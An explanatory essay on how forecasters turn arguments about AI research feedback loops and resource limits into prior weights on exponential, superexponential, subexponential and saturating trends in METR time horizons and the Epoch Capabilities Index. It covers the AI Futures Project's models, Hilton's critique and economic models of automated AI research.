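# How arguments about AI feedback loops and limits become prior weights on trend shape

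## Curve families, prior weights and why theory enters the forecast

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a chart that plots some measure of what AI models can do against their release dates. The forecaster picks a type of curve, fits it to the points and extends it. Several types of curve pass close to the same points, so the choice hardly matters over the years already measured, but a few years further on it can matter more than anything else in the forecast.

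Growth should accelerate if AI systems speed up AI research, and slow if data, electricity, chips or money run short. A forecaster can turn either argument into a prior weight, the probability they assign to a type of curve before taking the trend data into account. Much of the disagreement over when very capable AI will arrive is about these weights.

### Two measures of progress

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It is a measure of difficulty, and has nothing to do with how long the AI itself takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity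 tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success as the tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a simple version of that curve, which in slightly changed notation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a is the model's ability and b is the rate at which longer tasks get harder. The right-hand side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). If b is fixed and a rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially.

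GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) put the doubling time at four months. Estimates for single models are rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

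The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores on Epoch AI's selection of 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve with s · (C − D). Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, all these values can be estimated together. Epoch can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, even when older benchmarks have become too easy to tell new models apart.

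ECI units are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen linearly since then, by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

### Four families of curve

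A curve family is a set of curves that share one formula, such as all exponentials, whose parameters the forecaster estimates from data. In the table, H is the time horizon, H₀ is its value today, and t is the time from today. The other letters are positive parameters, except m, which is the date when the logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, L.

| Family | A typical formula for H | Doubling time |
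|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H₀ · 2^(t/T) | Always T |
| Superexponential | H₀ · (1 − t/S)^(−k) | Shrinks in proportion to the time left before S |
| Subexponential, no ceiling | H₀ · (1 + t/c)^k | Lengthens in proportion to c + t |
| Saturating (logistic) | L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Close to (ln 2)/k at first, then longer; no doubling from L/2 upward |

The superexponential formula here is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at time S, which is called a finite-time singularity. Real growth need not follow the formula that far. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that in finite natural systems, friction usually slows growth long before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. Some superexponential formulas have no singularity. For example, if the number of doublings grows with the square of time, doublings keep getting shorter but the curve is finite on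 every date.

Saturating growth is strictly a kind of subexponential growth, since its doubling time also lengthens. A forecaster who gives weight to both has to define "subexponential" as covering only curves without a ceiling, or saturating growth will be counted twice. A logistic curve also gives little early sign of its ceiling. Its last doubling, from a quarter of the ceiling to half, takes only about 1.6 times as long as a doubling at the start.

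Forecasters often express the choice of curve as a single number, the doubling factor d, which is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before it. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1, and subexponential if d is above 1. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. After one year the horizon is about 108 hours if d is 1.1, 128 hours if d is 1, and 167 hours if d is 0.9. According to METR, error bars on a single model's horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so the measured horizon of a model released that year could fit any of the three curves.

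After three years, the same values of d give about 1,700 hours, 8,200 hours and 60 million hours. At 167 working hours a month, these equal about ten months, four years and 30,000 years of work. Four months later, the curve with d = 0.9 reaches infinity. Published forecasts are similarly sensitive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a parameter of this type in its timelines model, and METR observed in January 2026 that changing it can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

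### Prior weight, likelihood and posterior weight

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine theory with the data. The prior weight of a curve family is the probability that the forecaster gives it before using the trend data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that family is the right one. Divide one family's likelihood by another's and the result is the Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the data favour the first over the second. The posterior weight is the family's probability after the data. For two families, the rule in terms of odds is

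posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Two forecasters consider only exponential and superexponential growth, and the data favour superexponential growth by 2 to 1, a Bayes factor of 2. The first gave superexponential growth a prior of 50% (odds of 1 to 1), so her odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. The second gave it 5% (odds of 1 to 19), so his become 2 to 19, or 9.5%. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them grew from 45 percentage points to 57. They would need much stronger data to nearly agree. A Bayes factor of 1,000 would put them at 99.9% and 98.1%.

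With more than two curve families, the forecaster multiplies each family's prior weight by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A prior weight of zero therefore stays at zero whatever the data. According to Gizmodo, the Bayesian mathematician Irving John Good gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could change his mind.

The Bayes factor itself depends partly on prior judgement, because a family's likelihood is an average over its curves, weighted by how plausible the forecaster considered each one beforehand. Superexponential curves with d = 0.99 fit nearly any record that an exponential fits. Curves with d = 0.5 reach infinity within two of their initial doubling times, and the record since 2019 already excludes them. A forecaster who spreads the superexponential weight evenly between 0.5 and 1 will therefore compute a lower likelihood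 for the family than one who keeps it close to 1.

On present evidence, the Bayes factors look modest. *Think Fast* (2026) found that exponential and hyperbolic curves fit its horizon data almost equally well, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) judged a plateau plausible from METR's own data. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the prior weights.

### Shape depends on the axes

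Before forecasters can put a weight on "superexponential growth", they have to specify what is growing and what it is plotted against, which need not be time. Many arguments about AI concern effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, and round the product down to about tenfold a year.

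Suppose that the horizon doubles each time effective compute grows 2.15-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, and the trend is exponential whether plotted against calendar time or against effective compute on a log scale. If AI tools then speed up the work on algorithms, so that effective compute grows tenfold in the first year, twentyfold in the second and fortyfold in the third, the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.1 and then 2.5. Growth is now superexponential over calendar time, but it is still exponential on the log scale of effective compute, because each doubling takes the same 2.15-fold increase. The argument that AI will accelerate research is about growth over calendar time, so a steady trend against effective compute doesn't refute it. How capabilities depend on compute is also uncertain, and Genewein and colleagues think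 that exponential growth in effective compute could yield linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between.

The vertical axis matters as much. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. The straight line on the ECI chart and the steep upward curve on METR's are therefore much the same trend in different units, and a straight ECI line is not evidence against exponential growth in the horizon. If 5 points continue to correspond to one doubling, which is not guaranteed, superexponential growth in the horizon would make the ECI line bend upward.

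A bend in the trend can also come from how time horizons are measured. Nguyen and Fithian used 228 of METR's tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model therefore gets from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A period of fast doubling may partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty rises little. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper without any change in the models.

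The shape of the trend also depends on which tasks and models the chart includes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November 2026. METR's updated plot includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models perform less well on work that calls for judgement. For example, METR staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

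Unreleased models, by contrast, suggest a faster trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation in which scores for Anthropic's models, on the company's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. As thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue for one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. These observations are compatible because they concern different curves, so a prior weight supported by one does not automatically apply to the other.

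### Two arguments and four positions

The argument for acceleration goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Current versions of the argument don't need to start with such a machine, because AI that merely helps researchers may already make the next model arrive sooner.

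The argument for saturation is that this kind of growth depends on finite supplies of the data, chips, electricity and money needed for training. If spending on AI hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for the past decade, it would be about 9,500 times higher in ten years.

Few forecasters reject either argument outright. They differ over how to get from arguments like these to weights, and there are four main positions.

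Some forecasters base their prior weights on conceptual arguments. METR's January 2026 note, by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, accepts the argument that an AI as general as a human would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. By this argument, the horizon must at some point grow superexponentially, because an exponential never reaches infinity. The argument leaves open when the bend begins and how sharp it is.

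Others derive the weight from a growth model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI capabilities, human researchers and computing power produce better algorithms, and works out when the feedback loop accelerates by itself. This depends on elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. Contrary to Good's "unquestionably", progress in these models could slow even if AI took over research completely, provided that the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough or some scarce input held the loop back.

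A forecaster can also start from limits, estimating which input will run short first and when, and weight subexponential or saturating curves accordingly. The forecaster then also needs to forecast inputs such as power supply and investment, and to allow for the possibility that better algorithms will make up for scarce inputs.

Some forecasters prefer to rely on the measured trend. METR fits an exponential to its time-horizon data because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential that small changes in the data would greatly shift the estimated ceiling. Naam also wants data to replace theory, but he trusts records of real work more than benchmarks and therefore expects slower growth. Both still have to choose a prior, since a forecaster who extends only the exponential has in effect given that curve family all the weight.

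## The case for giving superexponential growth weight on conceptual grounds

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates coding in early 2027 and overtakes the best humans at every cognitive task about a year later. To explain why such an early date was plausible, two of the forecasters involved, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, modelled when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of their model extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system, so its forecast depends heavily on the curve family used.

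### The 45% weight and the doubling rule

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each chose prior weights in *Timelines Forecast*. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. These weights leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research, which the model adds separately.

They gave one empirical reason and one conceptual reason for taking superexponential growth seriously. The empirical reason was that METR's data for 2024–2025 showed a doubling time of 3.5 months, half the longer-term figure, though based on few data points. The conceptual reason was that, for humans, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure this would carry over to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

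In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland said that past data have little to do with his belief that growth will eventually be superexponential, although he prefers a curve that fits them. He recalled that when he set the weights, he thought growth was probably superexponential. But he knew of little empirical support and saw that many people disagreed, so he gave the two main families similar weight. The 45% was therefore a compromise between his view and other people's.

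The model uses a constant doubling factor d. If the first doubling takes time T, then

time for the nth doubling = T · d^(n − 1)

time for the first n doublings = T · (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

The median estimate of T was 4.5 months, and d was 0.9 for superexponential growth. The second and third doublings then take about 4.1 and 3.6 months, and the tenth takes about 1.7. The total time for any number of doublings stays below T / (1 − d), which is 45 months here.

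The starting point was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10 work-years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Ten work-years is just over 16 doublings from 15 minutes. Before the model's other adjustments, those doublings take about three years if each takes 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9), six years if they all take the same time (d = 1), and fourteen years if each takes 10% more time than the last (d = 1.1).

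### Separating task length from automated research

Horizons could grow superexponentially over time because each doubling needs less progress than the last, or because AI speeds up the research that produces the progress. When Lifland revised the model in May 2025, he called the first effect "inherent" superexponentiality and simulated the two effects separately.

Lifland also dropped the fixed 45%. In the revised version, growth has a 25% chance of being superexponential from the start, and the chance rises as the horizon lengthens, because he finds the arguments stronger for long tasks. That change made the median arrival of the superhuman coder five months later. A better treatment of diminishing returns to software research made it 13 months later. With all the revisions, the median went from August 2027 to February 2029.

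The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is a more thorough rebuild. It plots the horizon against the logarithm of effective compute instead of time. Each doubling of the horizon now requires d times as many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute as the one before, where d is the doubling factor and has a median value of 0.92.

In this model, automated research leaves d unchanged but makes effective compute grow faster, so the same doublings arrive sooner. A slowdown in investment, chip production or hiring delays them, and Lifland expects such a slowdown within a few years if AI has not automated much work by then.

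Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon needs a third of an order of magnitude more effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The first doubling then takes four months. If each doubling needs 0.92 times as many orders of magnitude as the last (d = 0.92), the tenth takes 1.9 months. If automated research has also raised effective compute growth to a hundredfold a year by then, the tenth takes just under one month. A chart of horizons against release dates would show only the combined acceleration, not how much each effect contributed.

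The forecast uses the horizon trend only up to the full automation of coding. The project separately estimates the time from there to the automation of all AI research, and then to broadly superhuman AI.

Lifland's weight on superexponential growth has since risen. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written as the new model neared release, concluded that 45% had been too low. By August 2026, Lifland put about 90% on superexponential growth and 10% on exponential and subexponential combined.

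The two figures are not directly comparable, because every superexponential curve in April 2025 had d = 0.9, while the newer 90% covers a wide range of values of d. Lifland notes that d = 0.99 counts as superexponential but makes little practical difference. The 16 doublings above would take 68 months with d = 0.99 and 73 months with exponential growth. A forecaster can therefore raise the weight on superexponential growth without bringing the forecast forward much, and the project's new model gave later dates overall than the original. Kwa, who works at METR, notes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that there is little data on how far below 1 d should be.

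### The argument from infinite horizons

Two conceptual arguments support the weight. METR's time-horizon paper contains a version of the first:

1. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon.
2. Developers will build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute.
3. If the horizon doubled with each fixed increase in the logarithm of effective compute, it would still be finite at that point.
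4. So at some point before then, the horizon must grow superexponentially.

An AI has an infinite horizon if its success rate never falls to the 50% or 80% threshold, however long the task. In Nguyen and Fithian's formula, where the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), an AI with ability a = 4 completes 98% of one-minute tasks. Its horizon is about four hours if the slope b is 0.5, and about 1,100 hours if b is 0.25. If b is zero, it completes 98% of tasks at every length, so its horizon is infinite even though a is still 4.

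An infinite horizon doesn't require any physical quantity to become infinite. This answers the common complaint that superexponential trends are "unphysical", as a physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog wanted to call them. That worry is reasonable for trends in energy use or the number of chips.

Lifland predicts that the curve of success against task length will flatten as AI gets better at long tasks, which would lower b in the formula, though he says this may not be happening yet. The early data show no sign of it. *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* lists the slopes that METR's code produces from its original data, where b is 0.49 for GPT-2, 0.56 for the first GPT-4 and 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Up to early 2025, horizons grew because a rose, and b did not fall.

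Humans have a gentler slope in the same data, 0.39, but it still implies a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half. METR grades an AI on whether it completes the task, and its human testers also fail more often on longer tasks. This is a problem for the first premise, because an AI could beat humans at every task length and still have a finite horizon. The project acknowledged this in an earlier write-up, quoted in the discussion under Hilton's post, and said it was unclear whether AI would ever reach an infinite horizon.

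By December 2025, Lifland had come to think that an AI that surpasses humans at long tasks would likely have an infinite 80% horizon. In his section of the AI Futures Project's response, he describes three possibilities for such an AI. Its success rate could rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or drop below 80% at some extreme length. Only the third gives a finite 80% horizon, and he considers it substantially less likely than the other two, though not negligible.

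Lifland's reasoning depends on a stricter definition of success than METR's. The AI must finish as quickly as a typical human at an AI company who does similar work, using no more than a proportionate share of computing power. A longer task therefore allows more time and computing power, which a fast AI can spend on repeated attempts. Lifland imagines human coders sped up 100 times, who could try each task 100 times. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and they can tell when they have succeeded, they complete the task 87% of the time. At a million times human speed, a chance of 1.6 in a million per attempt is enough for an 80% success rate. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that success is easy to recognise, which is doubtful for a project lasting years.

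A commenter on Hilton's post argued that no real system is perfectly reliable. An AI that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks must do worse on ten-million-year tasks, even if each longer task is just ten of the shorter ones in a row. If failures are independent, its success rate falls to 50% after 69 of the million-year tasks, which gives it a horizon of 69 million years. The project replied that this was the main argument against expecting a finite-time singularity.

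Exponential growth can reach any finite horizon, however long. Starting from 16 hours and doubling every four months, a horizon would reach 69 million work-years in about 11 years. So if even the most capable AI has a finite horizon, the third premise no longer implies that the trend must bend.

### Human time or intrinsic difficulty

The argument also depends on what "task length" means. The project defines it as the time successful humans need. Others use it to mean intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps or subtasks. On that reading, there are always harder tasks, so even a superintelligent AI would have a finite horizon, and an exponential could continue indefinitely. Lifland sees the appeal of an intrinsic measure but knows of no precise proposal for one. METR's data use human time.

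The project does not expect every measure of AI to accelerate. Its best guess is that the ECI will keep rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, because the ECI is not defined relative to human working time. If that is right and d is 0.92, then after ten more doublings of the horizon, the next doubling should correspond to about 2 ECI points, down from roughly 5 when the index launched. A ratio that stayed near 5 would count against inherent superexponentiality.

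Human time becomes an awkward measure for very long tasks, though. METR bases its task lengths on how long people took when they succeeded. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, gave the example of tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, and that take that person an hour. An AI that completes 30% of them has a 50% horizon of less than an hour by METR's method, although it does far better than people in general. Lifland would rather define a task's length as the time a typical worker would take if they kept going until they finished, even if that meant trying every possible strategy. That definition is cleaner, but nobody could measure the length of a task that would take centuries.

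Kwa points out that a practical problem arises at much shorter task lengths, because METR's tasks are self-contained while most human work that lasts months involves other people. METR's results therefore can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

The second premise is the most contentious because it assumes that the current path leads to superintelligence. Someone confident that horizons will keep growing exponentially can reverse the argument. If superintelligence requires an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches one, then the current path does not lead to superintelligence, and reaching it would take some new method that breaks the trend. METR's own statement applies only "if such systems are ever developed".

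The argument therefore links two probabilities without showing what either should be. A forecaster who thinks it 90% likely that the current path leads to an AI better than humans at every length, and 80% likely that such an AI would have an infinite horizon, must give at least 72% to superexponential growth at some point to be consistent. Another forecaster who agrees on the second probability but puts the first at 20% must give it at least 16%. The first forecaster can use her 72% as a prior weight, but not as independent evidence that superintelligence is coming, since she derived it from that belief.

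The 72% covers superexponential growth that begins at any point, even very late. The forecast needs a weight for superexponential growth between today's horizon and the one a superhuman coder needs, and growth could stay exponential until after that. Lifland finds a late, sudden change implausible, because AI would have to jump from failing at most long tasks to succeeding at tasks of every length. He expects a gradual transition that becomes noticeable earlier, but describes this as a best guess.

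### The argument from long-horizon skills

The second argument gives a reason to expect the bend to begin earlier, and it doesn't depend on anyone building a superintelligent AI. As a simplification, Lifland divides the abilities involved into specialised knowledge and what he calls long-horizon agency, which includes planning, breaking a task into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes.

1. Short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while long tasks depend mostly on long-horizon agency.
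2. Agency skills are similar from one task to the next, and a long task uses them over and over. Specialised knowledge is more varied.
3. AI improves faster at a set of similar skills than at a set of varied ones, for the same increase in effective compute.
4. So the longer the horizon already is, the less effective compute the next doubling needs.

Lifland told AXRP that an AI capable of 100-year tasks already has nearly all the skills it needs for 500-year tasks, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge. He admits he has struggled to state the argument in a formally sound way.

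The third premise needs the most support. Suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate. Doubling its horizon then means halving that rate. The same skill, error correction, helps with every halving, but each halving won't necessarily take less effort than the last, because the remaining mistakes might be the hardest to catch.

Skills also may not transfer between short and long tasks in AI as they do in people. An employer can learn a lot about how someone will do a job from a week's trial, because people who do well for a week tend to do well for longer. But AI systems can already pass many short trials for jobs they can't do.

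Hilton, a former mathematician who works at the AI safety organisation ARC, doubts that there is a skill that lets humans do projects of any length. He suggests that a project requiring ten million years of human work is harder than ten projects of a million years each, because someone has to combine ten intricate pieces of work. He compares the argument to the claim that, once an AI has mastered chess tactics, going from a rating of 3400 to 3500 should take fewer new skills than going from 2400 to 2500. He says progress in chess has not followed that pattern.

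Lifland finds it "extremely unintuitive" that going from 1 million to 10 million years would take as much effective compute as going from 1 to 10 hours. A programmer who moves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks often has to do much more planning and debugging. Lifland argues that someone who can already make steady progress for a million years needs hardly any new skill to continue for ten million. He also rejects the chess comparison, because a rating of 3400 is far above any human's, whereas he thinks an AI that can do million-year human tasks is roughly at top human level. In chess terms, going from 1 million to 10 million years would be like moving from a rating of 2799.99 to 2799.991, while going from 1 to 10 hours would be more like gaining 100 points.

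Lifland's reply is persuasive about million-year tasks, if humans really could keep making progress for that long, but the forecast depends on tasks that take between about a day and perhaps ten years. In that range, both the need for new knowledge and the difficulty of combining large pieces of work seem real. Lifland's intuition is that substantial superexponential growth begins at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, and his estimates of d were closer to 1 for short tasks than for long ones. The model uses one value of d throughout, which he considers too aggressive for short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the formula because he found no equally simple one that matched his views better.

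### What Hilton and Lifland disagree about

Hilton also argues directly for exponential growth. Training an AI on tasks twice as long gives it feedback half as often, so he expects that doubling the horizon takes about twice the training compute. If compute and training efficiency grow exponentially, so does the horizon. He thinks a superexponential trend is fairly likely eventually, but he expects it to come from AI speeding up AI research rather than from long tasks sharing skills.

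In a 2026 post, he separates the steps of this argument. The "AI time horizon", roughly the amount of output an AI must produce to get one unit of feedback, should grow in proportion to training inputs. To reach a conclusion about METR's measure, he has to assume that the AI time horizon tracks the time humans need, an assumption he calls speculative.

Lifland and Hilton both expect measures that don't depend on human time, such as the ECI, to show no inherent acceleration. They disagree about whether the time a task takes humans keeps pace with its difficulty for AI. If humans are unusually inefficient at very long tasks compared with AI, steady AI progress will look superexponential when measured in human hours.

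Mathematics may provide a test, and Hilton says that strong evidence of superexponential growth there would count substantially against his argument. He quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who saw AI progress from problems that take a human mathematician about five seconds to problems that take one minute, ten minutes and then 100 minutes, with about a year between steps. Brown guessed from this tenfold yearly growth that AI might solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set with a $1 million reward each, in 2028. Brown says it happened much sooner.

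That would be a break from the exponential, but Hilton wants a more careful measurement before drawing conclusions. Announcements favour the open problems that AI solved, whereas a time horizon requires a success rate over many comparable problems. The measurement also depends on how much computing power is spent on each problem and which mathematicians are used for comparison. If the acceleration is real, automated research could still be responsible, but Hilton doubts that it is a major factor because Epoch AI's mathematics version of the ECI did not speed up over the same period. The AI Futures Project's view predicts this pattern of a faster-growing human-time horizon alongside a steady ECI trend.

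## Deriving the curve from a model of automated research

If the trend does turn superexponential, Hilton expects the cause to be AI speeding up AI research. Some forecasters use economists' long-standing equations for how research effort turns into progress instead of weighting curve families directly. They put priors on the equations' parameters, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which together determine the curve's shape. The weight on superexponential growth is then the total probability of the parameter values that make growth accelerate.

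The main advantage is that researchers can estimate the parameters from historical data, such as how much software has improved each time research effort doubled, in fields from computer chess to language models. No such data exist for the doubling factor for AI tasks that take a year. Two forecasters who disagree can also find out which parameter they disagree about.

### From economic growth to AI research

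*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) proposed the basic equation to fix a problem with earlier theories, in which economic growth was proportional to the number of researchers. *Growth* (Jones 1998) explains that those theories implied growth would accelerate as the population grew, which did not happen in the twentieth century. In Jones's version, ideas can get harder to find, and long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, so exponential growth ends if that number stops growing.

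*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) adds machines that do research to a model of economic growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, growth can stay exponential even with a fixed number of researchers, because those researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over every research task, economic output in the model can become infinite in finite time.

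Tom Davidson applied this approach to AI in 2023. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), his model covers partial automation and all the inputs to AI progress, including hardware research and spending on computing power. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson then asked the narrower question of whether software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI can do all AI research. They compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the research effort behind it had grown.

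### The law of motion

Let A be software efficiency, here the amount of research that AI can do per unit of computing power, and let R be research effort. The model assumes that A improves at the speed

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is between 0 and 1 and reflects how well research can run in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort speeds up progress by only 52%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive and reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

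g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises.

Suppose that humans do the research and that their effort grows at a constant rate n. More effort pushes g up, and harder ideas push it down. The logarithm of g changes at the rate λn − βg, so g falls whenever it is above λn/β and rises whenever it is below. It therefore settles at

g = λn/β

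and A grows exponentially. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If research effort doubles every year, A doubles r times a year.

Past growth in A would therefore look exponential whether r was 0.8 or 1.2. To estimate r from that growth, a forecaster also needs to know how fast research effort was growing.

If human effort stops growing before AI can replace it, the solution is A₀ · (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β), where A₀ is the initial value of A and g₀ is its initial growth rate. Growth is then subexponential but has no ceiling. With β = 0.5 and g₀ = 1 per year, A quadruples in two years, whereas exponential growth at the same initial rate would multiply it by 7.4.

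### When AI does all the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, Z. Research effort becomes R = Z · A, because an AI that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same chips. The growth rate is then

g = δ · Z^λ · A^(λ − β)

A 1% increase in A adds 1% to the automated workforce, which raises the growth rate by about λ%. The same increase makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by about β%. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. It slows if r is below 1 and continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three cases and adds that the acceleration lasts only while r stays above 1.

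When λ and β differ, the full solution is

A(t) = A₀ · [1 − (λ − β) · g₀ · t]^(−1/(λ − β))

If λ − β is positive, the expression in brackets reaches zero at t = 1/((λ − β) · g₀), and A becomes infinite. The table shows the factor by which A has grown if the initial growth rate is 1 per year, so A at first doubles about every eight months.

| Years | λ − β = −0.1 | Exponential (λ = β) | λ − β = 0.1 |
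|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 357 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

Two years after AI takes over the research, the accelerating curve is only 26% above the exponential and the slowing curve is 16% below it. These gaps are much smaller than METR's error bars on a single model's horizon, so early data would be poor evidence for telling the curves apart.

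Each of these curves has a constant doubling factor, d = 2^(−(λ − β)), which is 0.93 for the accelerating curve and 1.07 for the slowing one. The research model can produce the same kind of curve that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed for time horizons, but here d is determined by the research parameters λ and β.

Acceleration on this path always ends in a finite-time singularity, because A speeds up its own improvement. Aghion and colleagues also describe an economy in which machines make all the goods, technology improves at a constant rate, and growth accelerates without a singularity.

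The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and A reaches infinity in year 10. With λ = 0.24 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.2, but A reaches infinity in year 25. A forecaster can infer only the ratio of λ to β from steady past growth, so predicting dates also requires a prior on λ itself.

An r below 1 doesn't imply slow progress either. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose research effort jumps 300-fold and λ is 0.4. The growth rate then rises about tenfold, from 1 to 10 per year. If β is 0.5, then r is 0.8, and growth starts to slow immediately but takes nine years to fall back to 1 per year. By then A would be ten billion times larger, so some other limit would probably have stopped the growth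 first. A forecaster who puts all the weight on subexponential growth could still expect several years of extremely fast progress.

### From a prior on r to weights on shapes

Suppose a forecaster's best guess for r is 1.2, and she is 90% confident that it lies between about 0.6 and 2.3. If she represents this belief as a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a log scale), there is a 68% chance that r is above 1. That is her weight on superexponential growth if AI does all the research on fixed computing power. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of AI doing all the research within the forecast period, this route to acceleration contributes 34%, before she allows for partial automation or other causes.

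This calculation gives exponential growth no weight. With fixed inputs, growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, and a continuous distribution gives any single value a probability of zero. Jones made a similar criticism of the earlier growth theories, which produced steady growth only if past discoveries helped current researchers to one precise degree.

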